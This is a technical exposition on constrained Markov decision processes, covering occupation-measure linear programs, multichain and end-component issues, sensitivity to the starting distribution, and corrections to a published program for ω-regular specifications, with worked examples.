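Bowling and colleagues show that constrained problems can violate independence and continuity. The reach-avoid example illustrates the failure of independence. A designer may prefer any policy that meets the 0.9 threshold to any that does not and, among those that meet it, prefer more success. This designer prefers "always $a$" to "always $b$" because only the first meets the threshold. Independence requires this preference to hold when each policy is given weight one quarter in a mixture with "always $a$". The first mixture is still "always $a$", with success 0.5. The second plays $b$ a quarter of the time, meets the threshold and has success 0.525, so the designer now prefers it, which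 violates independence.

The designer's preferences violate continuity. The designer ranks the optimal mix first, "always $a$" second and "always $b$" third. Adding any amount of "always $b$" to the optimal mix breaks the constraint and makes the result worse than "always $a$", so no combination of the optimal mix and "always $b$" is exactly as good as "always $a$".

A defender of the hypothesis can accept this and conclude that the designer is being irrational. When the random draw comes up $b$, the agent takes an action that the designer would have rejected on its own, only because the agent would have played $a$ if the draw had been different. Someone standing next to the robot on that run faces a 40% risk, whatever happens on other runs.

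A risk threshold limits the share of runs that go wrong. An operator of many robots, or a regulator who certifies them, may care about this rate, which is not a property of any single run. I don't expect preferences about such rates to satisfy the independence axiom.

 

A designer who can say how many successes would make up for one unsafe run can use that number to weight the two in a sum, which then expresses the goal correctly without a constraint. If the designer has only a limit on risk, perhaps because a regulator set it, the weight is unknown, and finding it means solving the constrained problem first. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects more broadly that a scalar reward presupposes that all goals are comparable on one scale, and argues that researchers should be open to other ways of describing goals.

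Some tasks other than constrained problems also cannot be expressed by any reward based on the current state and action, as *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a given task is one of them. In one of its examples, the agent has two actions available in each of two states, and the task is only to take different actions in the two states.

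A compromise is to let the reward change during learning. Zahavy and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, show that no fixed reward captures a class of problems that includes constrained MDPs, and recast these problems as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the reward. Primal-dual methods have the same structure, and in them the second player chooses the multiplier. Szepesvári similarly concludes that the reward hypothesis is too limiting for problems with constraints, but that good methods for a single reward remain useful as components of methods for several.

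### Wrong specifications and arbitrary thresholds

A safety constraint can be wrong even when it is stated separately from the objective. If the label $u$ covers only some of the dangerous states, a policy can avoid $u$ with probability 0.99 and still be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) observes that designers may be unable to write down either the cost function or the limit, and infers both, though an inferred constraint can also be wrong.

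The designer must also choose the threshold, since the mathematics does not determine it. In the reach-avoid example, raising $q$ from 0.9 to 0.95 halves the use of $b$ and lowers the success probability to 0.5125, while any $q$ up to 0.6 allows the agent to play $b$ always. The multiplier helps the designer judge such choices because it measures how much success is lost per unit of safety gained. If action $a$ succeeded with probability 0.05 instead of 0.5, the same threshold of 0.9 would limit success to 0.1875, and each unit of safety would reduce success by 1.375 units instead of 0.25, which might well lead the designer to choose a different threshold.

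Small risks that never go away cause a harder problem. If every action has even a one-in-a-million chance of entering $u$, the highest achievable probability of "never enter $u$" is zero, so no positive threshold is feasible. The designer then has to weaken the specification, for instance to "avoid $u$ for the first 10,000 steps", and must also choose the number of steps.

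## Linear programs over visit frequencies

A linear program maximises a linear function of several variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. A constrained MDP can be written as a linear program if the variables describe how often the agent uses each action in each state, rather than how likely it is to choose that action once there.

### Linear programs and their vertices

The reach-avoid problem from the previous section is already a small linear program. If $x_a$ and $x_b$ are the probabilities of playing $a$ and $b$, the agent solves

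$$\max\ 0.5x_a+0.6x_b\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_a+0.6x_b\ge 0.9,\quad x_a+x_b=1,\quad x_a,x_b\ge 0 .$$

The points that meet all the conditions form the feasible set, which here is the line segment from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.75, 0.25)$. With more variables it is a polytope, a shape with flat faces like a polygon or a cube. A vertex is a feasible point that does not lie strictly between two other feasible points. The segment's vertices are its two ends. The first has value 0.5, and the second, which is the optimum, has value 0.525.

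If the feasible set is bounded and not empty, some vertex is optimal. An optimal point that is not a vertex lies inside a segment of feasible points, and the objective changes at a constant rate along that segment. The rate must be zero, because otherwise moving in one of the two directions would improve on the optimum. The point can therefore move along the line containing the segment, without changing the objective, until another inequality becomes an equality. Each move leaves fewer directions for the next, and when none is left the point is a vertex.

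In a program with $m$ equations and non-negative variables, a vertex also has at most $m$ non-zero variables. If more than $m$ were positive, the equations could not fix them all, so some small change and its opposite would both be feasible, and the point would lie between two other feasible points. An inequality counts towards $m$ too, because adding a non-negative slack variable for the unused room makes it an equation. The reach-avoid program then has two equations and three variables, so at least one variable is zero at each vertex. That variable is the slack at $(0.75, 0.25)$ and $x_b$ at $(1, 0)$.

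### The discounted program

The probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$ are awkward variables for planning, because the chance of being in a given state at step 3 involves products of the choices at steps 0, 1 and 2. The occupation measure avoids these products. In a discounted problem it is

$$x(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\Pr\nolimits_{\pi}(s_t=s,\ a_t=a).$$

The variable $x(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the agent would use action $a$ in state $s$ if the process stopped after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The expected discounted reward is $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)$, which is linear in $x$. The expected discounted total of any other signal $g$ that a constraint limits is also linear in $x$.

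Not every choice of numbers $x(s,a)$ describes a real policy. An agent that is in $s$ either started there, with probability $\beta(s)$, or arrived from some earlier state, and each arrival comes one step later and so picks up another factor of $\gamma$. This gives one flow-conservation equation per state, and the full program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a)\\
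\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a} g_i(s,a)\,x(s,a)\ \ge\ b_i \quad\text{for every constraint } i,\\
& \sum_{a} x(s,a)=\beta(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every state } s .
\end{aligned}$$

Adding up the flow equations shows that the variables sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the feasible set is bounded. Some authors multiply everything by $1-\gamma$ to make the sum one, and the limits $b_i$ then need the same factor.

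The agent recovers a policy from a solution by taking proportions:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}x(s,a')} .$$

Where the denominator is zero, the policy can take any action because it never reaches that state. To check that $\pi$ has the visit frequencies $x$, we substitute $x(s,a)=\pi(a\mid s)\,y(s)$ into the flow equations, where $y(s)$ is the denominator. With $\pi$ fixed, this gives as many equations as there are unknowns $y(s)$, and they have only one solution because $\gamma<1$. The true visit frequencies of $\pi$ also satisfy the flow equations, so they equal $x$. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) states the general result that the flow equations are necessary and sufficient for $x$ to be the occupation measure of some policy. The visit frequencies of policies with memory satisfy the same equations, so in a discounted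 problem a stationary policy can match the visit frequencies of any policy with memory.

Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard treatment of these programs. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), linear programming solves a fully known MDP in time polynomial in the length of its description if all its numbers are rational.

### The average-reward program and an example

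For long-run averages, $x(s,a)$ is the share of steps on which the agent uses $a$ in $s$. Over any stretch of time, the number of arrivals in a state and the number of departures from it differ by at most one, so in the long run the two rates are equal:

$$\sum_{a} x(s,a)=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\ \text{ for every } s,\qquad \sum_{s,a}x(s,a)=1 .$$

The second equation is needed because doubling or halving every variable would leave the first one true. The objective, constraints and recovery formula are unchanged, but the starting distribution $\beta$ no longer appears. Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, give this program for several costs, under an assumption about the MDP that justifies dropping $\beta$.

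As an example, a machine has a working state $G$ and a repair state $W$. In $G$ it can run *fast*, which pays 1 and leads to $W$ with probability 0.5, or *slow*, which pays 0.6 and leads to $W$ with probability 0.1. Otherwise it stays in $G$. Repair pays nothing and always returns the machine to $G$. The operator allows at most 20% of the time in repair. The program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\max\quad & x_{\text{fast}}+0.6\,x_{\text{slow}}\\
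\text{subject to}\quad & 0.5\,x_{\text{fast}}+0.1\,x_{\text{slow}}=x_W,\\
& x_{\text{fast}}+x_{\text{slow}}+x_W=1,\\
& x_W\le 0.2,\qquad x_{\text{fast}},x_{\text{slow}},x_W\ge 0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The first equation is flow conservation at $W$. The one at $G$ has the same content and adds nothing.

Using the two equations to eliminate $x_{\text{fast}}$ and $x_{\text{slow}}$ from the objective gives a reward of $0.5+0.5\,x_W$. Reward increases with time in repair, so the machine should use its full repair allowance, $x_W=0.2$. The slope of 0.5 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. The remaining equations are $x_{\text{fast}}+x_{\text{slow}}=0.8$ and $0.5x_{\text{fast}}+0.1x_{\text{slow}}=0.2$. Subtracting a tenth of the first from the second gives $0.4x_{\text{fast}}=0.12$, so $x_{\text{fast}}=0.3$ and $x_{\text{slow}}=0.5$. The machine should therefore run fast in $G$ with probability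 $0.3/0.8=0.375$.

| Policy in $G$ | $x_{\text{fast}}$ | $x_{\text{slow}}$ | $x_W$ | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 0 | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.545 |
| Fast with probability 0.375 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Always fast | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |

Always running fast earns the most but keeps the machine in repair a third of the time. Under the optimal policy, the chance of a breakdown on each step in $G$ is $0.375\times 0.5+0.625\times 0.1=0.25$, so the machine spends on average four steps working for every one in repair, as the limit requires.

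A mixture policy that draws "always fast" with probability 0.45 and "always slow" with probability 0.55 before the run has the same occupation measure as the stationary policy. But under the stationary policy, a run spends 20% of its time in repair with probability one, while under the mixture, 45% of runs spend a third of their time there. The program limits only the expected share, so it does not distinguish between the two policies.

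### One extra choice per constraint

Without the limit on repair, the feasible set of the example is the segment from "always slow" to "always fast", and both vertices are deterministic policies. The limit cuts the segment short, and at the new vertex the machine has to randomise between slow and fast.

Counting variables shows how much randomisation is necessary in general. Suppose a solution visits $n$ states. Their $n$ flow equations add up to an identity, so one is redundant, and the requirement that the variables sum to one replaces it. (The flow equations of unvisited states reduce to $0=0$ on the actions in use.) With $K$ constraints there are at most $n+K$ independent equations, so a vertex has at most $n+K$ non-zero variables. Each visited state has at least one of these, which leaves at most $K$ for additional actions.

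In the machine example, $n=2$ and $K=1$, and the three non-zero variables are $x_{\text{fast}}$, $x_{\text{slow}}$ and $x_W$. A machine with a thousand states and one limit would still have an optimal policy that randomises in at most one state, between two actions. With two limits, the policy might randomise between two actions in each of two states, or among three actions in one state.

A constraint that does not bind does not allow an extra non-zero visit frequency, because its positive slack variable is already the extra non-zero variable. Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, count one non-zero variable per flow equation plus one per binding constraint in the discounted program. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, give a matching result for mixture policies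 with total costs, in a process that can end in a cost-free absorbing state. Every vertex of their set of finite occupation measures comes from a deterministic stationary policy, and with $K$ constraints, under mild conditions, some mixture of at most $K+1$ such policies is optimal.

### What goes wrong when there is more than one place to settle

A recurrent class of a policy is a set of states that the policy never leaves once inside and in which it keeps returning to every state. An MDP is unichain if every stationary policy has exactly one recurrent class and possibly some transient states, which it eventually leaves for good. The machine is unichain because both ways of running it eventually lead to repair, and repair always leads back to $G$. As Singh and colleagues note, the average reward and costs of a stationary policy on a unichain MDP do not depend on the starting state, so the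 program can ignore it.

An MDP that is not unichain is called multichain. The robot with the charging station and the trap is an example. If the robot starts at the station or in the trap and always waits, it stays where it started, so this policy has two recurrent classes.

The average-reward program can fail on a multichain MDP because the recovered policy may not achieve the visit frequencies in the solution. For example, an agent starts in the first of two rooms, and at each step it can stay or move to the other room. The program accepts a solution in which the agent spends half its steps staying in the first room, half staying in the second, and none moving. This satisfies flow conservation because each room's inflow equals its outflow. But the recovered policy is to always stay, so the agent never leaves the first room. If the designer had required the agent to spend half its time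 in the second room, the program's solution would meet that requirement but the policy would not.

*Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia, Beckus and colleagues, 2020) uses essentially this example and shows that the usual extension of the program does not help. The extension, due to Denardo and Fox (1968), adds a second set of variables that track how the agent gets from its start to the states it settles in, which rules out solutions the agent could not reach. The even split between the rooms satisfies the added constraints, because the agent could move across at the outset with probability one half. But the recovery formula returns a stationary policy, which cannot record that the move was meant to happen once, and only in half of the runs.

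How serious this is depends on whether the agent can go back. In the two rooms it can, and a policy that moves with probability 0.001 at each step spends half its time in each room. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) proves that something similar holds for every weakly communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from some states that it leaves for good under every policy. The occupation measures of stationary policies then fill the program's feasible set except for some boundary points. The set they form may not be convex, but stationary policies still come arbitrarily close to the program's optimal value. Policies that come close may take a long time to approach their long-run averages. The agent that moves with probability 0.001 stays about a thousand steps in each room before moving, so a short run may look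 nothing like the long-run average.

If the door opens only one way, so that the agent can go from the first room to the second but never back, approximation fails as well. A stationary policy either never leaves the first room or eventually leaves it, so one room gets all of the time in the long run. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, use this example to correct an earlier paper's claim that stationary policies can approximate every achievable combination of averages. An agent with memory can give each room an expected share of one half by tossing a coin at the start, but no stationary policy gives both rooms even 0.4.

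Their linear program handles any finite MDP by separating the journey from the destination. Let $y(s,a)$ be the expected number of times the agent uses $a$ in $s$ before it settles, and let $z(s)$ be the probability that it settles on reaching $s$. Then

$$\beta(s)+\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,y(s',a')=\sum_a y(s,a)+z(s)\quad\text{for every state } s,$$

$$\sum_{s\in C}z(s)=\sum_{(s,a)\in C}x(s,a)\quad\text{for every maximal end component } C .$$

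A maximal end component is an end component that is not contained in a larger one. The first equation means that the agent either leaves a state or settles there. The second makes the long-run share of time in each component equal to the probability of settling in it. The variables $x$ also satisfy the flow equations of the average-reward program, and the values $z(s)$ for states in maximal end components sum to one. For the one-way door, the even split has $z=0.5$ in each room and $y=0.5$ for going through the door.

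The resulting policy has two modes. It follows $y$ until a random draw switches it to $x$, which it then follows without leaving its current component. One bit of memory is enough, however many averages the designer constrains, and Brázdil and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for constructing the policy.

### Steady-state planning with stationary policies

Steady-state planning looks for a policy under which the agent spends prescribed shares of its time in given sets of states. It applies to aircraft maintenance, where the long-run failure rate of a component must stay below a small threshold, and to routing in communication networks. Atia and colleagues find stationary policies even for multichain MDPs by searching a smaller set of policies.

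They first find the terminal components, which are regions where the agent can get from any state to any other and which no action can leave. The program then forbids the agent from spending long-run time anywhere else. Its strictest form also requires $x(s,a)>0$ for every action inside a terminal component, which in practice means at least some small constant. In the two rooms, this forces the agent to move now and then, so the recovered policy visits both and its actual shares of time equal those in the program's solution. Atia and colleagues prove that this match holds in general.

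Requiring the policy to use every action wastes reward, so two looser versions relax this requirement. The first requires only that the policy keep returning to every state of each terminal component. This takes extra flow variables but lets the agent drop unrewarding actions. The second lets the agent abandon some of these states, as long as one recurrent class remains in each component. It has a sufficient condition for optimality and an algorithm that always terminates with a policy that meets the requirements, though not necessarily the best one.

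This restriction suits maintenance schedules better than safety specifications. The robot at its charging station can always choose to leave, and leaving may lead to the trap, so the station is not part of a terminal component, and the trap is the only one. Every policy in the three classes that Atia and colleagues define therefore ends in the trap, which excludes "always wait". A linear program for specifications such as "never enter $u$" must let the agent settle wherever it can choose to stay, as the program of Brázdil and colleagues does.

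Temporal specifications often make the product MDP multichain. *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (2021) combines temporal specifications with steady-state requirements. Its method allows the product to have several recurrent classes but requires them all to share some state of the original MDP. The agent's behaviour in the environment then has a single recurrent class, and the computed shares of time are correct.

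### Solving for one start and running from another

The starting distribution appears in the flow equations of the discounted program, and changing it can change which policies are feasible. An ordinary MDP always has a policy that is optimal from every state at once, but a constrained MDP may not.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* works through an example of Szepesvári's with two states, left and right. With $\gamma=0$, only the first step counts. A run that starts on the right earns a reward of 1 and a safety score of 1. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns a reward of 0 and a safety score of 0, or move right, which earns a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1. The expected safety score must be at least zero. If runs start on the left with probability $\rho\ge 1/2$, the optimal policy stays on the left with probability $(2\rho-1)/\rho$.

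For $\rho=3/4$ this is 2/3, and the expected score is exactly $\tfrac14\cdot 1-\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac13=0$. If every run starts on the left, the same policy scores −1/3 and violates the constraint. The policy satisfies the constraint on average only because the positive scores of runs that start on the right offset the negative scores of runs that start on the left. The solution includes no warning to the operator that it depends on this offset.

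Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, find the same effect in a larger problem. A motor has to hold a pendulum upright above a water surface, with limits on the pendulum's time under water and the motor's energy use. They divide the motion into 2,500 states and solve the program for three starting distributions: mostly upright, mostly hanging down, and uniform. They test each policy on 100 random starting distributions and count how often it meets both limits and comes within 0.01 of the best achievable reward.

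| Start used for planning | Share of random starts where the policy is feasible and near-optimal |
|---|---|
| Mostly upright | 0.33 |
| Mostly hanging | 0.01 |
| Uniform | 0.51 |

The policy for upright starts fails mainly because it breaks the energy limit. A pendulum near the top needs little torque, so the policy can use a lot of torque in positions the pendulum rarely reaches and still stay within the limit. From most other starts, the pendulum reaches those positions often. The other two policies use torque more sparingly and stay within the limits from a wider range of starts, but they earn somewhat less reward.

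Checking a policy's constraints from a new start is easy because its expected total of each signal is linear in $\beta$. Finding how much reward it loses would normally require solving the program again. Tercan and Ozay avoid this by using the dual program, which has one variable for each original constraint and whose feasible points all give upper bounds on the original optimum. The start appears only in the dual's objective, so dual variables computed for one start remain feasible for every other and bound the best reward there. On the pendulum, this took 0.03 seconds, while re-solving took about 16 minutes, and the estimated shares were 0.26, 0.01 and 0.51. A designer who wants the limits to hold from each starting state separately can make the policy depend on where the run began, but this requires solving one program per starting state.

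The same difficulty can arise within a single run. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) discusses a constrained MDP, due to Haviv, in which the optimal policy from the initial state is no longer optimal from a state it later reaches. The paper explains that the agent uses up part of the constraint's slack on the way, so a new plan has to start from what is left. Suppose an agent must avoid $u$ with probability at least 0.9, and its first stage carries a 0.1 risk of reaching $u$. If it avoids $u$ in that stage and then solves the problem again with $q=0.9$, it may accept another risk of 0.1, which lowers the probability of avoiding $u$ over the whole run to 0.81.

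## Linear programs for the probability of satisfying a specification

Recurrence does not depend on how frequently a run visits the required states, so a linear program for specifications needs variables other than long-run visit frequencies. These other variables give, for each part of the product MDP where the agent can choose to stay, the probability that a run eventually stays there forever.

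### End components

An end component is a non-empty set of states together with a set of permitted actions in each of them. It has to meet two conditions:

- no permitted action can lead out of the set;
- using only permitted actions, the agent can get from every state in the set to every other.

In the robot example with the trap, the charging station $c$ with the action *wait* is an end component. The action *go* is also available at $c$, but an end component need not include every available action. The trap $u$ is also an end component. The target $t$ belongs to no end component, because the robot must return from $t$ to $c$ and can reach $t$ again only by taking *go*, which may lead to the trap.

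If two end components share a state, their union is also an end component, since the agent can cross from one to the other at that state. Maximal end components, which no larger end component contains, therefore never overlap. Wagner and colleagues also count each state outside every end component, such as $t$, as a component of its own with no permitted actions, so every state belongs to exactly one component. The August 2026 revision calls a component proper if the agent can stay in it.

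A simple graph search finds the maximal end components. It starts by permitting every action and splits the states into groups within which every state can reach every other. It then forbids each action that might lead out of its group, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The result depends on which transitions are possible, but not on how probable they are. If *wait* can lead into the trap, the robot can no longer stay at the charging station forever, whether the probability is one in a thousand or one half.

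End components matter because almost every run ends up in one. Luca de Alfaro proved in 1999 that under any policy, with probability one, the state-action pairs that a run uses infinitely often form an end component. For example, if a run uses action $a$ in state $s$ infinitely often, and $a$ leads to $s'$ with probability 0.01, then with probability one the run also visits $s'$ infinitely often, because each use is a new chance to reach it. The actions that the run keeps using therefore cannot lead out of the set of states it keeps visiting. The set is also connected, because the run eventually uses only these pairs and keeps returning to each of them, so its path links every state to every other. The argument also holds for policies with memory, because the transition probabilities do not depend on the past.

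Conversely, an agent that chooses uniformly among the permitted actions of an end component visits all of its states infinitely often with probability one. If the component contains a state from $F$, the agent can therefore satisfy "visit $F$ infinitely often" with probability one from anywhere inside it. An agent that settles in a component without such a state cannot satisfy the specification. The agent then only has to plan which component to reach and settle in, which is a reachability problem.

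### The collapsed MDP

In the August 2026 revision, Wagner and colleagues use this observation to build a smaller decision process, the collapsed MDP, which has one state for each maximal end component. An exit from component $C$ is a state in $C$ together with an action that $C$ does not permit there. The agent can reach any state in $C$ with probability one without leaving $C$, so the collapsed MDP makes all of $C$'s exits available at once. An exit $e$ leads to component $C'$ with probability $P(C'\mid e)$, the sum of its transition probabilities to the states in $C'$.

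If the component is proper, the agent can also choose to stay. Staying ends the collapsed run in one of four absorbing outcomes, depending on whether the component contains states from the objective's set $F$, the constraint's set $F'$, both or neither. The outcome "both" does not require the sets to overlap, because an agent that stays can visit every state of the component again and again.

Let $z_C$ be the probability that the agent chooses to stay in $C$, and let $y_e$ be the expected number of times it uses exit $e$. They play the same roles as $z$ and $y$ in the program of Brázdil and colleagues for long-run averages, which separates the journey from the destination. Flow conservation now applies to whole components:

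$$z_C+\sum_{e\in\mathrm{out}(C)}y_e=\beta(C)+\sum_{e}P(C\mid e)\,y_e\qquad\text{for every component } C,$$

where $\mathrm{out}(C)$ is the set of exits of $C$, and $\beta(C)$ is 1 if the run starts in $C$ and 0 otherwise. The left side counts the decisions that the agent makes in $C$, and the right side counts its arrivals there. Adding up all the equations cancels the exits and leaves $\sum_C z_C=1$, so every run settles somewhere. The program maximises the total $z_C$ of components that contain a state from $F$, while the total for components that contain a state from $F'$ has to be at least $q$.

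For example, suppose a robot can move freely between a dock and a hall on the ground floor. From the hall it can try an unreliable lift. With probability 0.5, the lift does not move and the robot returns to the hall. With probability 0.3, the robot reaches the upper floor, where it can move freely between a workshop and a second dock but cannot come down again. With probability 0.2, the robot is permanently stuck between floors. The objective is to visit the workshop infinitely often, and the constraint is to visit a dock infinitely often with probability at least 0.9.

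The three components are the ground floor, the upper floor and the stuck lift, and the only exit is the lift ride. Staying on the ground floor satisfies the constraint, staying on the upper floor satisfies both specifications, and staying in the stuck lift satisfies neither. With $y$ for the expected number of rides, the flow equations are

$$z_{\text{ground}}+y=1+0.5\,y,\qquad z_{\text{upper}}=0.3\,y,\qquad z_{\text{stuck}}=0.2\,y .$$

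The constraint $z_{\text{ground}}+z_{\text{upper}}\ge 0.9$ becomes $1-0.2y\ge 0.9$, so $y$ is at most 0.5. The highest achievable probability of reaching the workshop is then $0.3\times 0.5=0.15$. The robot stays on the ground floor with probability 0.75 and gets stuck with probability 0.1. Each time it decides, it tries the lift with probability $0.5/1.25=0.4$ and otherwise stays forever. The robot has to remember a decision to stay, and this affects the form of optimal policies on the original MDP.

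Every policy on the collapsed MDP eventually chooses to stay. If the agent could keep using exits forever with positive probability, it would circulate within some group of components without leaving it. Those components and the exits between them would form a larger end component, which contradicts their being maximal. The expected exit counts are finite for the same reason. After using an exit of $C$, the agent returns to $C$ with probability at most $r<1$, because certain return would make the exit part of the component. The expected number of uses is therefore at most $1+r+r^2+\cdots=1/(1-r)$. For the lift, $r=0.5$, so a robot that retries whenever it returns uses the lift twice on average.

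### Rabin conditions need two kinds of staying

End components are easy to classify for recurrence objectives because visiting more states never violates the objective. A Rabin pair $(A,R)$, however, requires the run to visit $A$ infinitely often and $R$ only finitely often. An end component is accepting for a specification if, for at least one of the specification's pairs, it contains a state from $A$ and none from $R$. A maximal end component that contains states from $R$ may still have a smaller accepting end component inside it, where the agent can remain forever.

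In the example of two rooms with a door that opens both ways, suppose the objective is to settle in the first room, so that from some moment on the robot never leaves it, and the constraint is to settle in the second. Both rooms belong to one maximal end component, which contains two smaller end components. In each of these, the robot stays in one room forever and satisfies one specification. No policy satisfies both on the same run, but a single variable for staying in the maximal end component, counted towards every specification that the component can satisfy, would wrongly give both a probability of 1.

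In the November 2025 version, Wagner and colleagues therefore give each component two stay variables, $z_C^{\varphi}$ for runs that settle in favour of the objective $\varphi$ and $z_C^{\psi}$ for runs that settle in favour of the constraint $\psi$. Let $M_\varphi$ and $M_\psi$ be the sets of components that contain an accepting end component for $\varphi$ and for $\psi$. Let $M_{\text{both}}$ be the set of components that contain one accepting for both at once. With the revision's expected counts for the exits, the program is

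$$\begin{aligned}
\max\quad &\sum_{C\in M_\varphi}z_C^{\varphi}+\sum_{C\in M_{\text{both}}}z_C^{\psi}\\
\text{subject to}\quad &\sum_{C\in M_\psi}z_C^{\psi}+\sum_{C\in M_{\text{both}}}z_C^{\varphi}\ \ge\ q,\\
&z_C^{\varphi}+z_C^{\psi}+\sum_{e\in\mathrm{out}(C)}y_e=\beta(C)+\sum_{e}P(C\mid e)\,y_e\quad\text{for every } C,
\end{aligned}$$

with all variables non-negative. In a component from $M_{\text{both}}$, both kinds of staying count towards both specifications. Elsewhere the agent has to divide its probability between them.

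The two-room example has no exits, so $z^{\varphi}+z^{\psi}=1$. The constraint requires $q$ of this total, leaving $1-q$ for the objective. Wagner and colleagues separately work out this special case, in which the whole product is one end component. If a single smaller end component is accepting for both specifications, the optimum is 1. If each specification has an accepting end component but none is accepting for both, the optimum is $1-q$. If only the constraint has one, the optimum is 0.

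Graph searches are again enough to sort the components into the three sets. For one pair $(A,R)$, the search deletes the states in $R$ from the component, finds the maximal end components of what remains, and checks whether any of them contains a state from $A$. For $M_{\text{both}}$, the search takes a pair from each specification, deletes both forbidden sets, and looks for an end component that contains a state from each required set.

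### An example with five components

The November 2025 version includes a product MDP with five maximal end components and a threshold of $q=0.9$. The run starts in $C_1$, where the agent chooses between two exits, $a$ and $b$.

| Component | Staying satisfies | Exits |
|---|---|---|
| $C_1$ (start) | neither | $a$: to $C_2$ with probability 0.75, to $C_3$ with probability 0.25; $b$: to $C_4$ |
| $C_2$ | both | to $C_4$ |
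| $C_3$ | neither | none |
| $C_4$ | the constraint | to $C_5$ |
| $C_5$ | the objective | none |

The program has more than a dozen variables, but it is easy to solve by hand. Let $z_i$ be the total probability of settling in $C_i$, and let $\alpha$ be the weight on exit $a$. Staying in $C_1$ earns nothing, so the weight on exit $b$ is $1-\alpha$. The flow equations for $C_2$ and $C_3$ give

$$z_2\le 0.75\,\alpha,\qquad z_3=0.25\,\alpha .$$

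Since every run settles somewhere, $z_2+z_3+z_4+z_5=1$. The constraint requires $z_2+z_4\ge 0.9$, so at most 0.1 remains for $C_3$ and $C_5$ together:

$$0.25\,\alpha+z_5\le 0.1 .$$

This has two consequences. The weight $\alpha$ can be at most 0.4, and $z_5$ can be at most $0.1-0.25\alpha$. The objective is therefore

$$z_2+z_5\ \le\ 0.75\,\alpha+0.1-0.25\,\alpha\ =\ 0.1+0.5\,\alpha\ \le\ 0.3 .$$

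The agent achieves 0.3 by using exit $a$ with probability 0.4 and then staying wherever it arrives. It settles in $C_2$ with probability 0.3, in $C_3$ with probability 0.1 and in $C_4$ with probability 0.6. Wagner and colleagues report the same optimum, but their list of non-zero variables omits the 0.1 in $C_3$, which the flow equation for $C_3$ requires. The omission does not affect the objective or the constraint.

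The agent never goes on to $C_5$ because exit $a$ gives more successes per violation. The threshold lets the agent violate the constraint in one run out of ten. Moving from $C_4$ to $C_5$ gains one success for every violation. Exit $a$ leads to a violation a quarter of the time and a success three quarters of the time, which is three successes per violation. The agent therefore uses all its permitted violations on exit $a$.

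### Cycles between components

The November 2025 version presents its program with the claim that the maximal end components of an MDP form a directed graph without cycles and that a run takes each transition between components at most once. The claim holds for the example with five components but is false in general.

Suppose a run starts in state $s$, whose only action leads to $t$. The only action in $t$ leads back to $s$ or to an absorbing goal $g$, each with probability 1/2. The states $s$ and $t$ do not form an end component, because the action in $t$ can lead to $g$. Each is a component of its own, and the run can move back and forth between them any number of times. The run reaches $g$ with probability 1, since it fails to do so in $n$ attempts with probability $2^{-n}$.

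The program as printed gives a different answer. Its equation for the starting component has only the number 1 on the right side and leaves out any later inflow. With $y_s$ and $y_t$ for the two exits, the equations are

$$y_s=1,\qquad y_t=y_s=1,\qquad z_g=0.5\,y_t=0.5 .$$

Half of the probability flows back to $s$ and disappears. If $t$ returned to $s$ with probability 0.99, the printed program would give a probability of 0.01 for reaching $g$, while the true value would still be 1. With a threshold of 0.9, the program would have no feasible solution, although every policy meets the threshold.

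In the revision, Wagner and colleagues define the exit variables as expected counts and add inflow to every component's equation, including that of the start. For this example the equations become

$$y_s=1+0.5\,y_t,\qquad y_t=y_s,\qquad z_g=0.5\,y_t ,$$

which gives $y_s=y_t=2$ and $z_g=1$. The run uses $s$ twice on average, so $y_s$ cannot be a probability, which is how the November version interprets it. The revision proves its equations by comparing how often a run enters and leaves each component, and this argument does not need an acyclic graph. It states the result only for recurrence, but the same counting works with the two stay variables for Rabin conditions.

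The November program's printed equations are correct if the run can never return to the starting component, even when there are cycles elsewhere. In the example, putting a new initial state in front of $s$ gives the right answer. When the run can return, the printed program counts every return as a failure, so its optimum is too low. The proof has a wider gap because it uses induction along a graph it assumes is acyclic. Cycles of this kind are common. The robot's product MDP has one between ($t$, done) and ($c$, done), since a robot that has reached the target can make further trips until it falls into the trap.

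A second flaw can make the optimum too high. The November version counts a lone state with no permitted actions as an end component, and its definition of accepting end components does not exclude such states. Read literally, its program would let the robot "settle" at the target $t$ and would give "visit $t$ infinitely often" a probability of 0.9. The true probability is zero, because the robot has to leave $t$ at once and risks the trap on every further trip. The revision avoids this error by allowing the stay action only in proper components.

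### The general method of 2008

Etessami and colleagues had already solved the planning problem, in which the transition probabilities are known, in 2008. Their method handles any number of ω-regular specifications by reducing the problem to one with several targets and then to a linear program.

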